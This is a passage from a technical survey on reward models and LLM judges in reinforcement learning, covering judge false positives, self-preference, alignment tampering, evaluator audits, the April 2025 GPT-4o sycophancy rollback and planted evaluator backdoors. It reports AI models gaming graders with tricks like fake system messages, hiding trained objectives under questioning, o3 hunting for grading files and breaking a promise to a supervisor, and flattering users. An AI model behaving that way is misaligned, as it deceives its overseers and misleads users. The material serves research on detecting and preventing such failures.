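where $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones. The gap is then 0.72 − 0.01, or 71 percentage points. It can never exceed $1 - a$, so a policy that is right 90 per cent of the time can inflate its pass rate by at most 10 points.

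Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, the model started at 84 per cent accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 points. Self-grading is therefore riskiest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are also where a developer most wants it to improve.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that graded itself became more accurate at first, but its accuracy later collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the right answer for just 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

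### Whether a separate judge catches the errors

One remedy is to use a different model as the grader. Zhou tested this by having several models grade the answers the policy gave before and after self-rewarding training.

| Judge | Relation to the policy | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same family | 57% | 77% |
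| Llama-3.1-8B | Unrelated | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unrelated | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | Mixed | 44% | 55% |

The policy had learned to write wrong answers that looked right to language models in general. None of the other models had supplied rewards, but all accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained. Freezing the judge would not have helped. On a smaller sample, an unchanged copy of the original Qwen3-4B accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 per cent of those from after it.

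Independence helped a little in one case. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy with the Llama judge, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 40 points, compared with 53 to 64 points when Qwen models of various sizes graded themselves. But Gemma, which is also unrelated to Qwen, accepted slightly more wrong answers than the policy's own model did. Once the reward required all three judges to agree, they accepted 73 per cent of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41 per cent. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that training, also accepted wrong answers more often.

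Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than changing the model. When Zhou told the Qwen3-4B judge to recompute the answer before giving a verdict, it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 per cent, even though it could still see the policy's answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only an exact match. When this version was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

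Having the judge answer first only works if it can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B could solve 93 per cent of the problems on its own, but on a set of coding problems, committing to an answer first made a weaker judge less reliable. The method also requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't extend easily to essays or medical advice. For problems with a definite answer, though, having the judge reach its own conclusion mattered more than using a judge from a different model family.

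### Judges that favour related models

For open-ended responses, developers also worry that judges favour text from related models. This is hard to measure, because a judge that prefers its own family's responses may simply be right. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same responses. They used models from four families, and no judge graded its own output. If $P(j, c)$ is the average support that a judge from family $j$ gives to responses from family $c$, the favouritism of family $f$ is

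$$P(f, f) - \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \neq f} P(j, f)$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses an average support of 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have given 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. Those two figures differ mostly because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

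Familiarity may explain much of the judges' favouritism towards related models. The judges gave each token in those models' responses about twice the probability they gave tokens in unrelated models' responses, and adjusting for this reduced the favouritism by 61 per cent. However, the order of the two responses mattered more than model family. Swapping them changed the winner in 55 per cent of comparisons.

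These models date from 2024, and studies that include newer judges have conflicting results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of this bias. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 judges on responses of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own, nine marked their own down and three did neither to any real extent. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the judges that favoured their own responses most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own down the most. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its frontier judges favoured their own families.

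A rubric does not reliably prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges graded against written criteria, and familiarity did not fully explain it.

A judge that added the same bonus to every response from its own model family would have no effect on GRPO, because all the responses in a group come from one policy. A preference for familiar text could affect training, because some responses in a group will be more familiar to the judge than others. A frozen copy of the original policy might therefore pull the policy back towards its old phrasing, much as a KL penalty does. None of these studies measured this effect, because they graded finished responses and did not train any policies.

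Favouritism probably matters more when a judge compares responses from different models. If the judge labels a mixed set of responses to train a scalar reward model, the reward model may learn to prefer the style of the judge's model family. It would then pass this preference on to any policy trained with it, even one from an unrelated family.

### How a policy can shape a separate reward model

A scalar reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses that the policy wrote, so the policy can influence the reward model before it is frozen. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can spread a bias that no annotator wanted. Alignment tampering requires only that the policy's better responses also tend to contain the bias, so it can happen without any intent on the policy's part.

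The researchers built such a policy from Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy tended to write either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a bad, often harmful answer that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1 per cent.

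When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it chose the version without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Human annotators who ranked the policy's responses showed the same pattern, so the problem did not come from using a language model as the annotator. The reward model was trained only on which response had won, and this data did not show whether the response had won for its quality or for mentioning AI.

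Hahm and colleagues then gave the trained reward model 1,000 pairs of responses that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI. In 76.9 per cent of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the response that mentioned AI. When they trained the policy with this reward model, the share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 19 to 100 per cent.

The researchers also tried four outside reward models, including Skywork's and SARM, that had never been exposed to the policy's responses. In the same test, these scored the version with "AI" higher in only 12.9 to 30.3 per cent of cases, so if anything they were biased against it. But when they were used to pick the best of several responses from the policy, the share of picks that mentioned AI still rose with the number of responses. The responses that mentioned AI were better, with an average score of −6.3 from Skywork's model, compared with −37.4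 for the rest.

An independent evaluator therefore cannot solve this problem just by being accurate, because quality and bias are linked in the policy's own responses. When Hahm and colleagues built a policy whose two kinds of response were about equally good, selection no longer increased the bias. When one kind was slightly better, picking the best of 16 responses raised the share that mentioned AI from 11 to 33 per cent.

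GPT-4.1's rankings show that a live judge would have amplified the bias too. But the scalar reward model had itself learned to reward the word, and could pass this bias on to other policies. When the researchers used reward models trained on the same comparisons to train an ordinary Qwen3-4B model, the share of its responses that mentioned AI rose from 10 to 21 per cent. The policy cannot shape an off-the-shelf judge, so in this respect a judge can be more independent than a reward model.

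The remedies that Hahm and colleagues tried had drawbacks. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses largely suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but it also slowed the improvement in response quality. A developer could use a rubric to penalise needless mentions of AI, but only after noticing them, and subtler biases may be harder to notice. The method that amplified mentions of AI also amplified sexist claims, promotion of Nike and Tesla, and arguments against shutting the model down.

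These policies were artificial, and it is an open question whether such links between quality and bias arise in ordinary training. The link was also unusually strong in the main experiment because the bad responses were extremely bad. However, a few tainted examples were enough to produce the effect. When just 5 per cent of the reward model's training pairs had the bias only in the preferred response, selection amplified the bias about as much as with the original data.

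### What a policy can learn about its evaluator

A policy usually discovers an evaluator's flaws by trial and error, but it could also learn about them from its training text. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

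Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. After the model had learned from the documents, they trained it to prefer responses that exploited all but five of the biases. It also came to exploit those five more, although it had encountered them only in the documents. After further training to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its aim, even when the questioner already knew it. Examining the network's internals was more informative, because one feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model became active when the model exploited a bias.

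The researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that a model can use written knowledge of an evaluator's flaws, but not that ordinary models do. This could become a disadvantage of keeping one reward model for years. Later policies may learn from text that includes published audits, such as the one that found Skywork's preference for triple spaces, and that information is still correct if the reward model hasn't changed.

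Other research looks at whether models come to care about graders in general. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It searched for grading files and speculated about hidden tests. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it mentioned that it might be taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training included no such tests. Longer reasoning alone did not explain the increase.

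Such remarks do not prove that beliefs about the grader change what a model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this directly. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour $f$ and the developer wants the opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

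$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the copy does $f$. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without it. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they said that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap is 78 points. For a version from earlier in training, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of only 16 points.

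The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was trained on any documents, so the 87 per cent does not mean the documents made it less honest. The difference came from the other copy, which kept its promises when it believed honesty would benefit it. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. In a test of coding style, the average gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

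None of these studies compares a fixed evaluator with a changing one, so they don't settle whether a fixed one is easier for a policy to learn about. A policy that learns by trial and error can exploit a flaw only if the flaw lasts long enough, which is a reason to change the evaluator. But a reward-seeking policy tries to work out what its evaluator rewards, whichever evaluator that is, so replacing the evaluator may only give it a new one to study. It can do this with either a scalar reward model or an LLM judge. A written rubric may even be easier to guess, because people write it in language the policy has also learned.

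### Rewards read from a model's internal features

A developer can also take the reward from a model's internal activity. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check a large set of claims and corrections. They then trained *probes*, small networks that read a language model's internal activity, to predict Gemini's verdicts.

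During reinforcement learning, the policy revisits a doubtful claim and either corrects or retracts it. A frozen copy of the original Gemma model processes the result, and a probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that the policy has fixed the problem. The training program multiplies this probability by scores for readability and relevance, which the frozen copy gives as an ordinary LLM judge.

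It matters that the probe reads the frozen copy and not the policy. The two possible rewards are

$$r_{\text{frozen}} = g(h_\phi(y)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\text{policy}} = g(h_\theta(y))$$

where $y$ is the text, $g$ is the probe, and $h$ is the internal activity of a model with fixed weights $\phi$ or changing weights $\theta$. The frozen reward can rise only if the text changes. The other could also rise because the policy's weights have changed, even if it writes exactly the same false claim. The probe would then give a better score to the same behaviour, and would also stop being useful for detecting false claims later. In a shorter account, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the researchers say that the frozen copy leads the policy to learn better text and not activity that fools the probes.

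The policy could still learn to write false text that the frozen copy represents as true, which would be ordinary reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this after 360 updates, and the probes worked about as well on the trained policy's activity as on the frozen copy's. They acknowledge that longer training might change this. Their probes use attention, a way of weighing different parts of the text, and this may also have helped. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites research in which models learned to evade simple linear probes but not attention-based ones.

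The complete system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims. The rest came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, with the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts. Scoring the first 300 updates with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything with web search.

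This evaluator shares ancestry with the policy, but its training data was labelled by Gemini, an outside model that could look things up. Those labels gave it some independence that its weights alone could not. The final measurement was less independent, because the same Gemini system also counted the false claims. The researchers checked examples by hand, but if Gemini consistently mistook a certain kind of false claim for a true one, the probes could learn the mistake and the final count would miss it.

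## Testing an evaluator before training begins

Before training, developers can attack a reward model or a pinned judge, fix the flaws they find and then freeze the version they tested. But during training, the evaluator scores far more responses than any tester gives it, and the training process keeps changing those responses to raise the score.

### Rare flaws and small tests

A training run of 300 updates with 256 responses per update produces 76,800 responses. If one response in 10,000 contains a pattern that the evaluator overrates, the run will produce about eight such responses even if training never makes the pattern more common. A tester who samples 1,000 responses from the same policy has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none.

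The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a clean test. If the tester finds no flaws in 1,000 sampled responses, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all responses are flawed. At that rate, the run could still contain about 230 flawed responses.

Testers can learn more from the same number of queries by recording probabilities instead of outcomes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. A model may refuse a request every time in testing and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it, which its token probabilities reveal. The researchers found that the chance for the riskiest of $n$ requests, $p_n$, grows in a regular way:

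$$-\log p_n \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

The researchers fitted the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a chance of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches about 1.8 at 100,000 requests, a chance of about 1.7 per cent. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

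A tester could apply the same formula to the probability that a judge accepts a bad response, although Jones and colleagues did not try this. Their forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, an assumption that does not hold for the responses in reinforcement learning.

A low average error in testing can be misleading because training changes which responses the policy writes. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a bound on a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a precedent for its own. For example, a reward model might be exactly right except on one response in 10,000, which it overrates by ten points. Its average error in testing would be 0.001 points.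 If the policy learned to write only responses of that kind, the average error would rise to ten points, although the reward model hadn't changed. The theorem does not establish how often training ends this badly, only that a low average error in testing cannot rule it out.

The rewards recorded during training do not reveal the problem either. In small neural network experiments, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the same training record could occur with very different levels of correctness, and only separate checks of the responses could tell them apart.

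### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy usually exploits only one or two of them in a run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin of Columbia University tested whether developers can predict the first one. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*:

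$$E = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per update, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern, so exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples of the pattern per update at the start of training.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems, and a judge marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the correct one. The researchers chose 14 patterns that contain no real answer, such as a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to have a proof. They measured the false-positive rates by submitting each pattern to seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, in most cases on 471 problems. They measured how often the policy wrote the patterns by sampling 4,000 responses for each set of problems, about 5 per cent of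 what one training run produces.

On its own, the policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to pick up. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so every pattern was rare in one policy and common in another. Planted examples made up about a quarter of the data.

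They then did 36 main runs of 300 updates, including three without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The false-positive rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in only six of these runs, and the policy's own rate alone did so in two.

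Six further runs used less artificial data. The researchers planted only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler measures. The table gives one of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at update 60 |
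| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone bracket | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, at update 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at update 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

For the claim of authority, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 gives about 3.3 rewarded examples per update. The judge was more likely to accept the claim of a proof, but the policy wrote it less than a third as often. Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs.

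It also gave a rough idea of when exploitation would begin. Doubling the exposure about halved the time before it began. The formula fitted to the main runs predicted that exploitation of the claim of authority would start at update 82, but it started at update 60. In the main runs, the policy had received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before its use rose sharply. Even if a pattern never appears in a test of 1,000 responses, it could still earn almost that many rewards in a run of this length, before any reinforcement makes it more common.

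A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer. One judge in the study was a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with extra training in checking answers. The training raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary responses from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent, but also raised its false-positive rate on the lone bracket from 13 to 63 per cent. On hard problems, policies exploited this judge in all three runs, but exploited the original in only one.

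### Hard prompts, later exploits and patches

Policies exploited judges in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems, and in none of the 12 on easy ones. GRPO's advantage formula suggests why. If a judge accepts two of eight responses and gives each a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 1.73. If it accepts five of eight, the advantage is 0.77. The policy seldom finds the right answer on hard problems, so a trick that the judge accepts gets a larger advantage there. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about 2.6 times what it would have been on easy problems. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would still be about twice as large. But the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

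*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies coding runs in which a strong verifier rechecks some of the responses that a weak one has passed. Its results suggest concentrating checks on groups in which few responses passed. When the strong verifier started with those groups, hacking on one set of programming problems fell to almost nothing within about ten updates. Checking groups in random order used about twice as many labels and left hacking at 36 to 52 per cent.

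Exposure predicts only which exploit comes first. In three of the four runs that paired a common pattern with one the judge accepted more readily, the second pattern later replaced the first. Once the first pattern appears in most of each group, a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common if the policy still writes it. A pattern with a high false-positive rate is therefore worth fixing even if its exposure is low.

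Fixing one flaw may also just expose the next. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy began exploiting another only 10 and 20 updates later than it had begun exploiting the original. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy first exploited the same pattern as before.

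The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers planted the patterns themselves. The study used one small policy and a list of known patterns, and it doesn't show how such patterns arise in ordinary training. A larger policy might develop one that nobody thought to measure. The results still support testing pinned judges before training. The researchers measured each judge with the same prompt and decoding settings that they used in training, so the false-positive rates applied to the evaluator that later gave the rewards.

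The results also show that testing an evaluator without the policy is not enough, because different starting policies exploited different patterns first against the same judge. A developer who keeps the judge frozen can reuse its measured false-positive rates for the next policy, but still has to remeasure how often that policy writes each pattern.

### Testing the evaluator alone

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives more encouraging evidence about tests that leave out the policy. Its policies explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and an exact program could compute which facts had determined the decision. Before training, the researchers gave each weakened checker pairs of explanations and measured its *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse one. One checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it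 did not penalise explanations for also citing irrelevant facts. Its selection error was 21 per cent. During training, the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant facts, and the checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

In the original set of runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact training roughly followed

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of updates in which the responses got different rewards. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for checkers that tended to overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrated them. With $s$ at 0.2 and $u$ at 0.6, the expected loss is 0.22 for an overrating checker and 0.09 for an underrating one. But when the researchers rebuilt the experiment with different software, $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The audit therefore predicted what kind of failure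 to expect, but not how large it would be. It wasn't entirely independent of the policy either, since measuring $u$ requires a short trial run.

The study also included an LLM judge, a Claude Haiku model that picked out which facts an explanation cited. It passed an audit before training, with a selection error of 9 per cent and a slight tendency to underrate explanations. The policy trained with it finished at 0.865, about the same as the average of 0.871 for exact rewards. Using the judge therefore did no measurable harm, though this was a single run.

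Most evaluators can't be checked against an exact program, so testers write pairs of good and bad responses. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of trick. For the legal and policy questions, two lawyers wrote or revised good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each to include one flaw, such as unsupported authority or a missing caveat. The flawed versions were nearly the same length as the originals, so a reward model couldn't tell them apart by length.

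The researchers tested eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. On the 967 pairs they kept for testing, the models preferred the good answer between 67.5 and 84.1 per cent of the time. Some types of flaw produced much worse results. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored 74 per cent overall, but when the flawed answer had simply dropped its caveats, it preferred the good one only 21 per cent of the time. Larger models were not always better, as the model with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than one with 3 billion. The benchmark did not include LLM judges, so it can't be used to compare the two designs. It also measures how an evaluator treats a trick, but not how often a particular policy would try it.

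### Letting a prompt optimiser look for the flaws

A tester can estimate what a policy would learn without training one. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, improve the policy's instructions without changing its weights. A program called GEPA runs the policy on a few tasks and shows the responses and their rewards to a stronger language model, which rewrites the instructions to increase the reward. If the average reward on those tasks rises, GEPA adds the new instructions to a pool of candidates, and the cycle repeats.

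If the evaluator has a flaw, the winning instructions often describe how to exploit it. In one task, the policy had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every possible objection to the chain. An LLM judge read the whole response and decided whether each link was valid. Honest objections could lead the judge to reject links, so a policy could score higher by declaring every link sound. If an instruction says to do this, an auditor can read it in seconds, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may do the same thing without mentioning it.

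The researchers compared the optimised instructions with the written reasoning of policies trained by reinforcement learning. For policies that often exploited the reward, the trick appeared more consistently in the instructions than in the reasoning. Deleting the lines that described it reduced the cheating and raised the true reward. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many policy responses to finish improving as optimising the instructions did, so it is practical for a developer to run this test first.

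The method needs only scores, so it can be used on scalar reward models, pinned judges and hosted judges. However, Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks simple enough for a policy to carry out without reasoning, and in most experiments they told the optimiser to look for exploits. An optimiser that works in plain English will probably also miss tricks that are hard to put into words, such as an odd string of symbols that scores well. The automated search for biases in Skywork's reward model has a similar limit, because a language model has to generate each candidate.

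### Retraining an evaluator on its failures

Once testers have found responses that fool an evaluator, a developer can train the evaluator on those responses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how well this protects a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Their attacks edited a bad response step by step until it outscored the good one, or added an unrelated sentence to a good response to see whether its score rose. They then trained a new version of the model on a mixture of attacks.

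| Attack | Success before hardening | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved or repeated words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen with the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible swaps suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Added unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The hardened model still failed against most determined attackers. The editing attacks could take up to 512 steps and try 256 variations at each, over 130,000 in all, and the researchers warn that smaller budgets make a model look more robust than it is. Hardening did slow the attackers, raising the average number of steps the plausible swaps needed from 49 to 83. Training on one type of attack gave uneven protection against others, so a developer who hardens a model only against known attacks may learn little about its resistance to new ones.

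Hardening the reward model improved policy training modestly. An LLM judge preferred responses from a policy trained with the hardened model in about 46 per cent of comparisons and those from the policy trained with the ordinary model in 40 to 43 per cent, with the rest tied. The policies trained with hardened models also stayed closer to their starting point.

Developers can automate the search for responses that a reward model misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards such responses, then harden the reward model by retraining it on a small set of them. They report average gains in robustness of 35 to 45 per cent. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, found that hardening an LLM judge prevented all the training collapses they had seen with the original judge. Those collapses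 had affected 5 of 10 runs on one set of problems and 3 of 10 on another.

Another option is to train a separate model to recognise exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an auditor against a second model that tries to fool it, then freezes the auditor and uses it to discount suspicious rewards:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

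Here $A$ is the auditor's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how harsh the discount is. With $\gamma$ at 1, a confidence of 0.1 cuts a reward of 8 to 0.8. Rewards must be positive, because the same discount would raise a suspicious response's reward from −8 to −0.8. The method's inventors argue that an auditor hardened against a deliberate cheat can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. But the auditor is also a frozen evaluator, and the policy could learn to exploit its blind spots.

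*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests the policy and the reward model together. A language model generates harmful requests and writes a harmful and a safe reply to each. The system then checks whether the policy complies with the requests and whether the reward model overrates the harmful replies. A policy that complies is less worrying if the reward model gives its reply a low score, since training can correct the behaviour. Cases where both fail are more dangerous because training would reinforce the harm. The researchers therefore repair the reward model first, then use it to train the policy.

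### Repairs that move the bias elsewhere

A repair can pass its own test and still make the trained policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of Skywork's reward models and, in some runs, subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

With $\lambda$ at 8, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points. The penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty had changed neither. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. Caveats take up space, so a length penalty adds to the bias against hedging that reward models already have. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only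 length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have approved the penalty.

They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test responses can reliably detect this. Their proof constructs four cases that have the same reward model, repair and test data, and differ only in the policy's starting point. The test results are identical in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test response. Yet the repair succeeds cleanly in the first case. In the second, the policy improves but picks up a different bias, in the third it picks up a new bias without improving, and in the fourth the repair simply makes it worse.

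Comparing the policies produced with the original and the repaired reward model helps show whether a repair removed a bias or moved the problem to another one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend making this comparison through a short training run or best-of-n selection with at least two starting policies, while tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as true quality. This can show that the problem hasn't moved to any of the tracked biases, but it can't rule out a move to one that nobody measured. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved.

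Direct edits to a reward model need the same caution. *HARVE* tried to repair the flaws its benchmark had revealed. Its edit was much like the one Fein and colleagues used, but it changed the weights of the layer that produces the score. Across the eight models, accuracy on the targeted tricks rose by an average of 21 points. For the largest model, however, accuracy on the other tricks fell from 82.8 to 80.9 per cent. On a separate benchmark, GRM-Llama-3.2 improved overall but dropped from 36.2 to 28.9 per cent on hard mathematics comparisons.

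### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-known case, checks before release failed on a whole model rather than a single evaluator. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

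OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model update's sycophancy partly to its rewards. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The harm probably depended on how the rewards combined, in which case an audit of one evaluator could not have caught it.

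OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The trial also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it.

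Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions within days and began returning users to the earlier version on 28 April. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model.

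This was a problem of coverage. The checks ran on the finished model that users would get, but they missed the flaw because most of them did not measure it, and OpenAI overruled the people who had sensed it.

### Planted backdoors

The flaws discussed so far are accidental, but someone could also plant one on purpose. They could tamper with an evaluator's weights or training data so that it scores normally until a secret trigger appears and then gives a high reward. Such a *backdoor* could survive any realistic amount of testing. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{25}$ five-token triggers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about a billion years.

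Smarter searches may not be much better at finding a backdoor. A language model that suggests plausible biases is unlikely to suggest a random string. A gradient search follows small rises in the score, but a backdoor might not affect the score until the whole trigger is present. Access to the weights allows more kinds of inspection, but none is guaranteed to find the trigger. If testing misses the backdoor, freezing the evaluator preserves it, and checking that the file is identical to the tested one will not reveal it.

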